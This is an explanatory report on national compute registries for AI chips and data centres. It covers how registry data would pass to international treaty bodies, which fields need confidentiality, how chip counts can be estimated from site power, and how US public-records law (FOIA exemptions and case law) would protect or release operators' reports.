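# Keeping Compute Registry Data Confidential and Passing It to International Bodies

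## What a compute registry holds and who could misuse it

A compute registry is a government record of AI chips, the data centres that house them and the computing power ("compute") they provide, based on reports that firms file. AI chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models. A basic entry gives the owner, the site's address, and the type and number of chips there. More demanding designs also require serial numbers and a description of how the chips are linked, which determines whether thousands of them can work together on one model.

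Such records are of interest because training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for months. The chips are expensive and specialised, so a government can count them in a way that it can't count algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases much of its verification scheme on locating and monitoring the chips.

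A compute registry kept within one country raises fairly ordinary questions of business secrecy. The questions get harder once a state agrees to declare its computing capacity to an international body, because rival governments may then see data that come largely from private firms.

### From the operator to other governments

An operator, the firm that runs a data centre, would report to a government office called the national authority. The authority would check the reports and compile them into a national declaration, which the state would send to a receiving body under a treaty. The receiving body is an international organisation whose permanent staff, the secretariat, would store and analyse the declaration. Part of the declaration would then go to the states parties, the states bound by the treaty.

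Other treaties already work roughly like this. Chemical firms report to their governments, which send declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives nuclear declarations under its safeguards agreements. Requiring firms to report to their governments takes domestic law. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and Commerce Department regulations required American firms to comply.

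To illustrate the chain with invented figures, suppose a country has three operators. Operator A has 120,000 AI chips at three sites (60,000, 40,000 and 20,000), operator B has 60,000, and operator C has 5,000.

The national authority in this country holds firm-level data, meaning data traceable to one firm or site. In its national declaration, the authority could pass on all of this data, down to the address of A's smallest site, or give only a single figure of 185,000 chips. Much of the argument about confidentiality concerns how much detail to include between these two extremes. Operator A deals with its national authority under domestic law, with courts and officials it knows. It has no such relationship with the secretariat, still less with a foreign ministry that receives a copy.

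### What exists in late 2026

No treaty requires states to declare their compute. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (UN News, via allAfrica, 2026) lists the elements he wants, which are shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help with these measures. The list does not mention compute declarations, though "basic transparency requirements" could be interpreted to include them. Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*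 (2026).

There has been little follow-up so far. Guterres repeated the call at the Security Council the next day, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Talks on verification might come to include a registry, but press reports up to 25 November mention no negotiating mandate or draft text. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. The discussion of compute in Barbados was about sharing it, with participants proposing regional pools of graphics processors for poorer countries.

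The US government has meanwhile moved toward letting companies regulate themselves. In September 2026, President Trump gathered a number of top executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

Domestic reporting requirements are only partly in place. The European Union collects reports from data centres in a database that serves its energy policy. The US Commerce Department came close to creating a compute registry in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Any American company that acquired or possessed a large computing cluster, or carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and include its plans for the following six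 months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, had required the department to collect the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

The rule set a high bar for clusters. It covered machines that a network of more than 300 gigabits per second connects and whose theoretical peak exceeds 10^20 operations per second. Scher and colleagues put the Nvidia H100, the chip that serves the field as a measuring unit, at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to cross the line:

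10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

If every chip in the invented country were an H100, operator A's largest site, with 60,000 chips, would fall well short of the threshold, and A would have no cluster to report unless it joined its sites with fast enough links. But the rule did not specify the numerical precision at which operations are counted. If they are counted in 8-bit operations, which the same chip performs about twice as fast, the threshold falls to roughly 50,000 chips and A's largest site exceeds it. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

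The bureau would have treated everything firms submitted as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President survey American industry for defence purposes. That section forbids disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. The bureau called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them, while proposing that companies send their first notifications by email. The proposal did not provide for passing reports to a foreign government or an international body.

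The proposed rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this halted the federal reporting requirements that depended on the order. AGORA, a public tracker of AI laws, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed and not enacted, though its entry is based on a copy of the text from November 2024.

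The power to demand such reports came from the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could probably try again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps that act in force. The bureau had already run a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024, and it presumably still has the answers, although the policy that prompted the survey is gone.

### What the proposals would have states declare

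The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed scheme for a declaration. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would file a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would also announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer. The register would include all three operators in the invented country, even C with its 5,000 chips. The gap between 16 chips and 101,000 suggests there is little agreement on what a registry is for. The Commerce Department wanted to know who could build the largest models for the defence industry, while Scher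 and colleagues want to rule out secret projects.

Other proposals would collect different information at different points in the supply chain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating chips through self-reports and physical inspection, or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then tracking them with cameras or security features on the chips. They note that a chip able to attest to its own location might reveal only its general area, so its operator would not have to disclose an exact address. The 2025 version of the report rates both a registry of chip owners and locations and a registry of data centres as highly feasible in under a year. It gives one megawatt of power, or about 1,000 H100s, as a possible threshold for the data centre registry.

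*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an internationally coordinated body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large buyers. An operator's purchases would appear in its suppliers' sales records, so the body could estimate the operator's capacity even if the operator had filed nothing. Confidentiality rules that protect only operators' own reports would not cover this information.

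*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of chip transfers alongside reports to the US government on large data centres and large cloud computing jobs. It leaves technical working groups to decide how governments would share those reports with each other, a question that is still largely open.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of secrecy. It separates declarations of ownership (who has which clusters) from declarations of use (what the clusters did). Declarations of use would contain training data, code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole these would have the product itself. Baker and colleagues therefore want states to check them only through technology that lets a verifier test a claim without seeing the material, such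 as chips that run an agreed program on encrypted data and release little more than a pass or a fail. Scher and colleagues propose more traditional safeguards for training data. Staff of the technical body would get supervised access, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors could not carry storage devices out of the building.

A compute registry, as defined here, records ownership. Baker and colleagues judge ownership declarations less sensitive because their contents are not as directly useful to competitors or adversaries, and they add that the same protective technology could cover them "if desired". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme risks leaking sensitive information. As a precedent for their register, they cite START I, the 1991 arms treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of weapons sites in a classified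 agreement. If chip locations need similar protection, the information in a registry is still far from harmless, even if it is less sensitive than other declarations.

### Four harms

Mishandling registry data can cause harm in four ways. A competitor can learn a firm's capacity. A foreign state can find targets or work around controls. The firm's own government can use the data for another purpose. Officials can also withhold data that the public should have.

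Baker and colleagues are probably right that competitors would learn little from a single snapshot. Many large data centres are public knowledge, and learning that operator A has 120,000 chips does not give operator B any of A's models. B could learn much more from a series of reports. With a new filing every 90 days, B could watch A's 20,000-chip site double in size, work out roughly when A will be ready for its next big training run, and set its own prices and purchases accordingly. A chip supplier could tell how badly A needs the next delivery. The forward-looking parts of the proposals, which are the Commerce Department's six months of plans and the draft treaty's advance notice of transfers, are worse still for A because they would reveal what it intends to do.

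The gravest risk from foreign states is military. Baker and colleagues accept that an adversary could use ownership declarations to choose targets. They answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding would lower the risk. The precedent only partly applies, because those two governments each held the other's coordinates, while a multilateral body might send one country's data centre addresses to states that have no large data centres and so have disclosed nothing comparable.

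How much a foreign state would learn from the registry depends heavily on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, using their physical footprint, power draw and other signs. If A's chips are H100s, all three of its sites are above that size. C's 5,000 chips are below it, so the registry might reveal more about the smallest operator than about the largest. Serial numbers and internal connections would be new information for a site of any size, because satellites can't see them.

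The same data would help a state evade controls. A leaked register would show which chips inspectors know about and, by omission, which they do not. Anyone planning to hide capacity could keep each stockpile just under the threshold or move chips between sites, tactics that Scher and colleagues foresee and prohibit. The transfer notices sent to the technical body would be more useful to a smuggler, because they would identify chips before they move. For international shipments, governments would also agree on the route and custody arrangements with that body.

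The firm's own government could misuse the data without a leak, because the national authority holds them lawfully and other offices will want them, including the tax office, the competition authority, the police and whoever plans the electricity grid. Some of those uses may be reasonable, but the operator would face consequences unrelated to the purpose for which it reported. Even a stated purpose can be very broad. Under the 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department wanted the reports to judge whether it should stimulate the development of certain models, whether those models were safe and secure enough for defence products, and how competitive American industry was. Those aims could cover almost any industrial policy. Baker and colleagues list the centralisation of information and power among the dangers of verification generally. A firm that expects its figures to be used in a tax audit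 also has a reason to distort them.

Excessive secrecy is the harm that operators and officials are least likely to complain about. If the national authority in the invented country withholds everything, people who live beside A's 60,000-chip site cannot find out from the registry what is there, and legislators cannot tell whether the national figure of 185,000 is plausible. Secrecy also makes the treaty harder to verify. Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier must confirm that declarations are complete as well as accurate, and they count open-source information among the supplementary ways to do this. Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, but an engineer who knows of an undeclared hall full of chips can report it as undeclared only with some idea of what the government declared. Excessive secrecy is easier to repair than a leak because officials can still release data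 they withheld by mistake, but someone outside the government has to know enough to ask for it.

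## Deciding which data need protection

A registry form detailed enough for a treaty would probably have at least eight fields: owner, site address, chip models and counts, power capacity, utilisation (how busy the chips are), customers, planned expansion and security arrangements. Officials have to sort these fields because some of the information is already public in county permit databases, while some, such as the guards' schedule, should stay secret. For each field, they need to know who would gain from the information, how long it would stay useful, and whether those people could already get it elsewhere.

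### What permits and satellites already show

Much of the information on the form is already public for the largest American sites. *Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains how it builds an open database of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also based on public data, estimated in April 2025 that its dataset covered 10–20% of capacity. The two projects count different things, so the difference between their estimates is not a growth rate, but outsiders can probably see more now than they could in April 2025.

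The owner and the address are the easiest fields to find. Data centres' backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and many local governments post the applications online, often with the address, the facility's owner, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. If no permit can be found, a large AI site is still recognisable from above by its cooling units, rows of generators and substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

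A site's address is useful mainly to a saboteur or a military planner, and it stays useful because the building doesn't move. But if a permit already gives the address of operator A's 60,000-chip site, withholding it from the registry adds no protection.

Operator C's address may need protection that A's does not, because it may be harder to find from public sources. C's 5,000 chips would need only about 10 megawatts (MW), and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 MW. Less information is also public outside the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data-centre projects in other countries and found no identifiable operator for 53% of them. For most projects, the number of chips was not public either.

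Power capacity is the most public of the technical fields. Epoch AI lists 1,246 MW for the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site it knows of, and 1,037 MW for Amazon's New Carlisle site. Grid planners and residents are as interested in the figure as competitors are, and it changes only with new construction. Companies also buy such data, and Operator B may already subscribe to the data-centre model sold by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model relies partly on satellite images, and companies use it for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

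### What they mostly can't see

Satellite images can show whether a data centre is running, but not how heavily it is being used. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, dates the opening of one building partly from the coloured blur of its cooling fans and the cars parked outside. The entry also uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, but that is the share of racks that hold equipment, which may be idle. Almost no one outside A would therefore know its utilisation. A customer who knew that a third of A's chips were idle would ask for a discount, and a foreign intelligence service could read a sudden jump to full use as the start of a training run. A single utilisation figure loses most of its value within months.

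Customers are also hard to identify from outside. Epoch AI says that AI developers' deals to rent computing power at a given site are often secret, and its *Google Omaha* labels its guess at that site's user "speculative". Other companies' filings reveal some relationships. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this company to be OpenAI, because OpenAI describes itself in those words. A customer list stays sensitive for as long as the contracts run. Disclosing it would also expose firms that never filed a report and so had no chance to mark anything as confidential.

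The form should also have separate fields for the chips' owner, their user and the facility's operator. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them and a third party operates the facility. A single field for "owner or user" would make a customer's name public.

Permits reveal the buildings in a planned expansion but much less about what will go inside them. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028, power for computing at Omaha will rise from 237 MW to 395 MW, a factor of about 1.7, while computing capacity will rise by a factor of about 4.5 because newer chips do more per watt. A competitor would learn most from the chip order and its delivery date. Plans stop being sensitive once the chips are running, and some lapse before that. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

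Details of a site's security arrangements are of little use to a competitor but would greatly help a thief or saboteur. Some security hardware is visible from the air, but guard schedules, alarm layouts and access rules are not, and they stay sensitive until the operator changes them.

### From megawatts to chips

The chip count looks like the obvious secret in the registry. Yet anyone who knows a site's power capacity and the type of chip can estimate it with one division:

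chips = site power ÷ (1.4 × 1.14 × server power per chip)

The 1.4 is the ratio of the whole site's power to its computing equipment's power at peak load, and accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI averaged it from two industry sources. The 1.14 accounts for network switches and other equipment outside the servers. In September 2026, Epoch AI put server power at 1,275 watts per H100.

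Suppose A's air permit points to a total of 120 MW for its largest site. If the chips are H100s, then

120,000,000 W ÷ (1.4 × 1.14 × 1,275 W) ≈ 59,000

The true number is 60,000. The central estimate is close to it because the invented permit figure is roughly what 60,000 H100s would draw under this formula, so the error range is more informative. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power draw to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives an 80% range of 42,000 to 83,000 chips for A's site. The 1.14 is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.00 to 1.35, but this barely widens the range for the chip count if the two errors are independent.

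Figures from Abilene give some support for the conversion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Crusoe, the company developing the site, disclosed a count of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives each building's computing power draw as 103 MW. At 1,833 watts per chip for the GB200, a Blackwell server system, the formula gives about 49,000 chips. Crusoe supplied both the power figure and the chip count, so this checks the watts per chip, not an outsider's ability to estimate the power. Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene gave total power figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building.

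The estimate gets much worse if the chip is unknown. The same 120 MW would supply very different numbers of chips:

| Chip at a 120 MW site | Central estimate | Range from the power error alone (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 98,000 | 70,000–138,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 59,000 | 42,000–83,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 41,000 | 29,000–57,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 39,000 | 28,000–54,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 21,000 | 15,000–30,000 |

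The Rubin row is the least certain. It uses a rating of 2.3 kilowatts per chip, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, and it assumes the same overheads as for the GB200. In a June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1.8 kilowatts per chip for one Rubin system, which would give about 27,000 chips. Having fewer chips does not necessarily mean less computing power, since 41,000 GB200s match about 104,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

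An outsider who can't identify the chip can therefore only place the count between 15,000 and 138,000. In practice the range is narrower, because Epoch AI can often guess the type from what a company was buying a quarter before the site opened. Still, the estimate depends mostly on the chip model. If a national authority withheld A's count but published its chip model and the exact power of its computing equipment, the only uncertainty left would be in the 1.14, and an outsider could place the count between 50,000 and 67,000. An outsider who knew the power and the count could also divide one by the other to get the watts per chip, and could then guess the model. Model and count should therefore have the same protection, and any power figure the authority publishes should be rounded and cover the whole site.

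A cluster's chip count soon becomes of little use to competitors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. At that pace, today's leading cluster will have a quarter of the top system's performance in 18 months. Serial numbers, if a form requires them, stay sensitive for as long as the chips work.

### Who marks the fields

American chemical firms file their treaty declarations with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is also responsible for the 2024 compute rule. *Part 718*, the confidentiality part of BIS's chemical regulations, combines two methods of marking data as confidential.

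Section 718.1 defines confidential business information by category. It lists financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data, and sales and marketing data other than shipment data. It also lists plant designs and operating methods, commercial sales and uses of a chemical, records of people and vehicles entering the site, and any operating detail that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals. The last category is trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for a Beijing seminar on the Convention, defines the term more loosely, as any information that gives its holder a commercial advantage because competitors and the public do not widely know it. The paper gives customer lists as an example.

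By Tanzman and Kellman's test, A's chip count stops being confidential once A announces it, whereas most of the categories in 718.1 do not depend on whether the information is public. Tanzman and Kellman also note that legal protection does not cover independent discovery. A could not object if a competitor worked out its chip count from cooling fans, but it could object if the national authority had supplied the missing number.

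BIS has already marked many form fields as confidential in a table attached to Part 718, so American chemical firms don't have to claim confidentiality for them. The forms are in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (BIS, 2025). For a plant that handles chemicals on Schedule 2, the middle of the Convention's three lists, the table marks nothing on Form 2-1, where the firm enters the owner, operator, street address and coordinates. On Form 2-2, which describes the plant, it marks only question 2-2.9, where the firm names the chemical and gives the production capacity in tonnes per year. It marks every field of Form 2-3, which holds the quantities made, processed and consumed, and every field of the form for planned activities.

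Applied to compute, that approach would mark chip models, counts, utilisation and plans as confidential, but not owners and addresses, which is close to what the public evidence suggests. However, BIS marks more fields for more dangerous chemicals, from nearly all of them for Schedule 1 to none on the main form for ordinary organic chemicals. Grading compute sites by size in the same way would be a mistake, because it would give the most secrecy to the big sites that outsiders already know best.

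If a firm wants anything outside the marked fields kept confidential, section 718.2 requires it to identify the item in a cover letter and describe how disclosure would be likely to cause competitive harm. This applies to most attachments, such as maps and diagrams, and to any "NONE" field that the firm considers confidential, as C might with its address. Unmarked fields may still be withheld from publication, since other exemptions may apply, and the United States labels all the facility information it declares to the OPCW as "protected".

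Advance marking takes firms little work and treats them alike, which helps an operator like C that may have no lawyer to write cover letters. But the regulator has to understand the industry well enough to predict which fields matter, and then keep the table current. The chemical forms in the December 2025 handbook still carry an approval date of January 2004. Chemical plants may change slowly enough for forms that old to work, but AI hardware changes too fast. A fixed table would also go on protecting a number that the firm had put in a press release.

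Item-by-item claims adjust to each case but create a lot of paperwork. With eight fields, three sites and an update every 90 days, operator A could make 96 claims a year, and an official would have to read the reasons for each. The harm test also fits some compute data badly. A firm can explain how a competitor would use its chip count, but the harm from a leaked alarm layout is a break-in rather than lost business, so a compute registry would need to accept security harm as a separate ground.

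The two methods can also leave a gap between them. The confidentiality provisions of the US chemical weapons act do not cover advance notifications of Schedule 1 exports and imports. BIS protects the export notices under export-control rules instead, but firms must identify any information they consider confidential in import notices. Advance notices of chip transfers could easily be left out in the same way if the drafters of a compute law considered only the main form.

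It is fairly easy to spot a firm that claims confidentiality for too much. It will tend to give the same justification for every field, or ask to keep secret a figure that its own executives have given to investors. For example, Oracle told analysts in September 2026 that it had delivered 618 MW at Abilene, so a five-minute search would show that the number is already public. Officials could check a sample of claims against permits and company statements, and compare operators with one another. If one operator lets its address be published and another asks to keep secret an address that is printed on a permit, the second should have to explain why.

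Under-claiming is harder to notice, because nobody complains until the data have been disclosed. The most likely signs are an attachment with no cover letter, or a report in which the firm marks the chip count as confidential but not the model and exact power. It will probably be more common among small operators. Tanzman and Kellman suggest trial submissions, in which the government evaluates how well a company's report protects its confidential data. They also note that the national authority does not have to rely only on the firm's own markings. For example, an official can mark a wiring diagram that the firm left unmarked.

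For compute, it is sensible to mark in advance the fields where a mistake would do serious damage or hurt a third party, and to let the firm argue for protecting the rest. The classification below applies this approach to a report that operator A files for its largest site in January 2027. "Confidential" means that release would hurt a firm's competitive position, and "highly sensitive" means that it would help someone attack the site, steal from it or evade inspection. An official reconsiders the label on the review date, but release is not automatic. The dates are judgements, and utilisation is a close call because a long series of readings deserves more protection than a single one.

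| Field | Class | Reason | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and facility operator | Public | The permit already gives the owner, and competitors gain little from either name | January 2028, or on a change of ownership |
| Site address | Public | The permit gives it and satellites show the site; C's address would start as confidential | January 2028 |
| Chip model | Confidential | With the power capacity, it gives away the count | July 2028, after about two doublings of leading systems |
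| Chip count | Confidential | Competitors and suppliers could use it, and with the power capacity it suggests the model | July 2028, together with the model |
| Serial numbers, if required | Highly sensitive | They help someone divert chips or hide them from inspectors | January 2032, or when the chips are scrapped |
| Power capacity of the whole site, rounded | Public | Permits and images reveal it roughly, and residents and grid planners need it | January 2028, or when A adds a building |
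| Utilisation | Confidential | It shows customers how much bargaining power they have and may reveal training runs | January 2028 |
| Customers | Confidential | Release would expose firms that did not file the report | January 2030, or when the contract ends |
| Planned buildings | Public | They appear in permit applications | July 2027, because plans change |
| Planned chip orders and delivery dates | Confidential | They reveal A's next move to competitors and suppliers | July 2027; once the chips run, the rule for the chip count applies |
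| Security arrangements | Highly sensitive | They would help an intruder and have almost no value for public debate | January 2030, and release only after A has replaced them |

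## Protecting reports from public-records requests

Public-records laws give people access to government documents by default, including documents that private firms supplied. If someone requests an operator's chip count, an official who wants to withhold it has to find an exemption that covers it, even if the registry form marks that field "confidential".

Suppose a resident beside A's 60,000-chip site asks for the report that A filed in January 2027. The resident doesn't have to give a reason in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. Operator B could make the same request through a law firm, also without giving a reason. Officials therefore have to assume that anything they release to a neighbour will also reach a competitor or a foreign government.

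### The American test for "confidential"

The request would go to the agency that holds the report, presumably BIS, which would have 20 working days to answer. Officials would review the report field by field, because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material. The usual exemption for business data is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that a "person", including a company, gave the government. An inspector's own estimate of A's capacity might fall outside the exemption, since the government would have produced it.

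For decades, most disputes were over the meaning of "confidential". Under *National Parks v. Morton*, a 1974 appeals court decision that other courts adopted, an agency usually had to show that release would probably cause the firm substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended that requirement. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual grocery stores took in food-stamp payments, and the lower courts sided with the newspaper. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case and won. According to the summary in the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential "at least" where its owner customarily and actually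 treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Six justices were in the majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). The other three would still have required genuine harm to the firm's business.

The words "at least" leave open whether information can be confidential without an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide this because the stores had received one. The drafters of a compute registry can avoid the question by writing the assurance into the rules, as BIS proposed to do in 2024 when it promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act. A would still have to show that it keeps its chip count private, which it could not do if its chief executive had given the figure to investors. And if the form states that the government will publish firms'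 addresses, no firm can claim an assurance for its address.

### Guard hours and chip hours

After *Argus Leader*, a requester has more reason to dispute a different requirement of Exemption 4, that the information be "commercial". The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, did so successfully after asking the Labor Department for federal contractors' workforce reports from 2016 to 2020. These reports counted each contractor's employees in ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that objected to release.

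In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the reports of five objectors whom the department had picked as representative. It ordered disclosure in July 2025. The court treated information as commercial only if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and found that headcounts met neither test. The law firm Cozen O'Connor explained in *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports* (2025) that the ruling opened the withheld reports to release unless the department appealed further.

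One of the five objectors, Allied Universal, was in a similar position to a data-centre operator. It sells hours of security guards' time, and the department argued that the number of guards Allied employs shows how many hours it can supply. The court answered that the volume of sales also depends on schedules, wages, overheads and work locations, none of which were in the reports, so the link between headcount and trade was too indirect. An operator that rents out its hardware sells chip hours, so a requester could argue that A's chip count, like Allied's headcount, shows only what A could supply.

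A could reasonably reply that the Ninth Circuit listed inventories as plainly commercial, along with the "number and types" of animals that one company had imported. A list of chip models and quantities is very similar. But A's chips are equipment rather than stock for sale, and if A trains its own models on them, it may not be selling chip hours either. The count would probably qualify as commercial, though this is not certain.

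Utilisation data strengthens the case. Over 90 days, 60,000 chips can supply 60,000 × 24 × 90, or about 130 million, chip hours. If the report also gives utilisation as 70%, a reader can work out that customers, or A itself, used about 91 million of them, which is close to a sales figure. Customer names and forecasts of future business have an even stronger claim to protection, since the court cited earlier decisions that treated both as commercial.

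The ruling also makes it harder for operators to argue that a series of quarterly reports deserves more protection than a single one. The Labor Department made a similar argument about annual headcounts, but the court held that collecting indirect data over several years does not make its connection to commerce more direct. On this reasoning, a number that is not commercial in one quarterly report does not become commercial because the government holds several years of reports.

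Exemption 4 gives the least protection to the registry fields that are most dangerous to disclose. Guard schedules, alarm layouts and, on their own, chip serial numbers don't describe an exchange of goods or services. The Ninth Circuit said explicitly that commercial consequences are not enough to make information commercial, so an alarm layout would not qualify just because a burglary would be expensive.

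FOIA also has no general exemption for information that would help an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy use Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold maps showing how far explosions might reach at a munitions base. The government could classify such material or try the exemption for law-enforcement records. Either might work for a registry, though they weren't designed for routine filings by private companies.

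### Harm returns, and the firm gets to object

Data that meet the *Argus Leader* test may still have to be released under a 2016 amendment to FOIA. The amendment lets an agency withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, held that Exemption 4 protects the submitting firm's commercial and financial interests. The agency therefore had to foresee harm to those interests, which restored something like the old harm test. A federal trial court in California had decided in 2019 that the loss of privacy was itself the harm. Under that reading, the 2016 rule would add almost nothing to Exemption 4's requirements.

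The Trade Secrets Act may also offer a way around the rule. The Act makes it a crime for federal officials to release certain business information without legal authority. If it covers everything in Exemption 4, release is already "prohibited by law" and the agency need not foresee any harm. The Ninth Circuit left that question open because it had already found the workforce data non-commercial. Until more courts answer it, A should assume that BIS will have to explain how a competitor could use the January 2027 count. That would be easy in 2027 but much harder in 2031, when most of those chips will be obsolete.

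A would normally hear about the request before any release. Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, requires agencies to notify firms when a request covers information the firms may want to protect, and to consider their objections. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Orders Release of Federal Contractor EEO-1 Reports*, the Labor Department gave this notice in the Federal Register in August 2022. It then released the reports of every contractor that had not objected. Operator C may have nobody reading the Federal Register, so it could miss such a notice and lose its protection. A registry with a few dozen operators can write to each of them instead.

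If BIS rejects A's objection, A can sue to stop the release. The Supreme Court recognised these "reverse FOIA" suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which also concerned workforce data. It held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to, and that a firm has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. That puts the firm in a weaker position than a requester. When a requester sues, the judge decides the question afresh and the agency has to justify its refusal, whereas in A's suit the judge usually asks only whether BIS acted lawfully and reasonably on the material before it. A's case therefore rests mostly on its letter of objection, which should contain the evidence A would want a judge to read.

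### Exemption 3: a separate statute forbids release

Congress can avoid most of these arguments by passing a secrecy law for the registry. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires an agency to withhold information and leaves it no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to be withheld. A judge then decides whether the statute qualifies and whether it covers the record. Nobody has to prove that the chip count is commercial or that the company kept it private, and the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm expressly does not apply to Exemption 3. The law can give alarm layouts and serial numbers the same protection as customer lists.

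A statute enacted since October 2009 qualifies under FOIA's Exemption 3 only if it specifically cites the paragraph containing that exemption, section 552(b)(3) of Title 5. The confidentiality provision of the Defense Production Act is older, so it probably qualifies without the citation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs much of BIS's work, cites the paragraph and covers information that firms submit under reporting requirements. The secrecy provision of the US chemical weapons act, 22 USC 6744, also relies on Exemption 3.

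If the drafters leave out the citation to Exemption 3, the result may depend on where the requester sues. In 2020, two appeals courts disagreed about a provision in a 2012 budget law that restricts the release of gun-tracing data but does not cite the exemption. The Ninth Circuit held that the provision was not an Exemption 3 statute, while the Second Circuit held that it was, because one Congress cannot dictate the wording that a later Congress must use. The Second Circuit may have the better constitutional argument, but an operator would be unwise to rely on it when adding a one-line citation would remove the doubt.

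### When an EU institution holds the report

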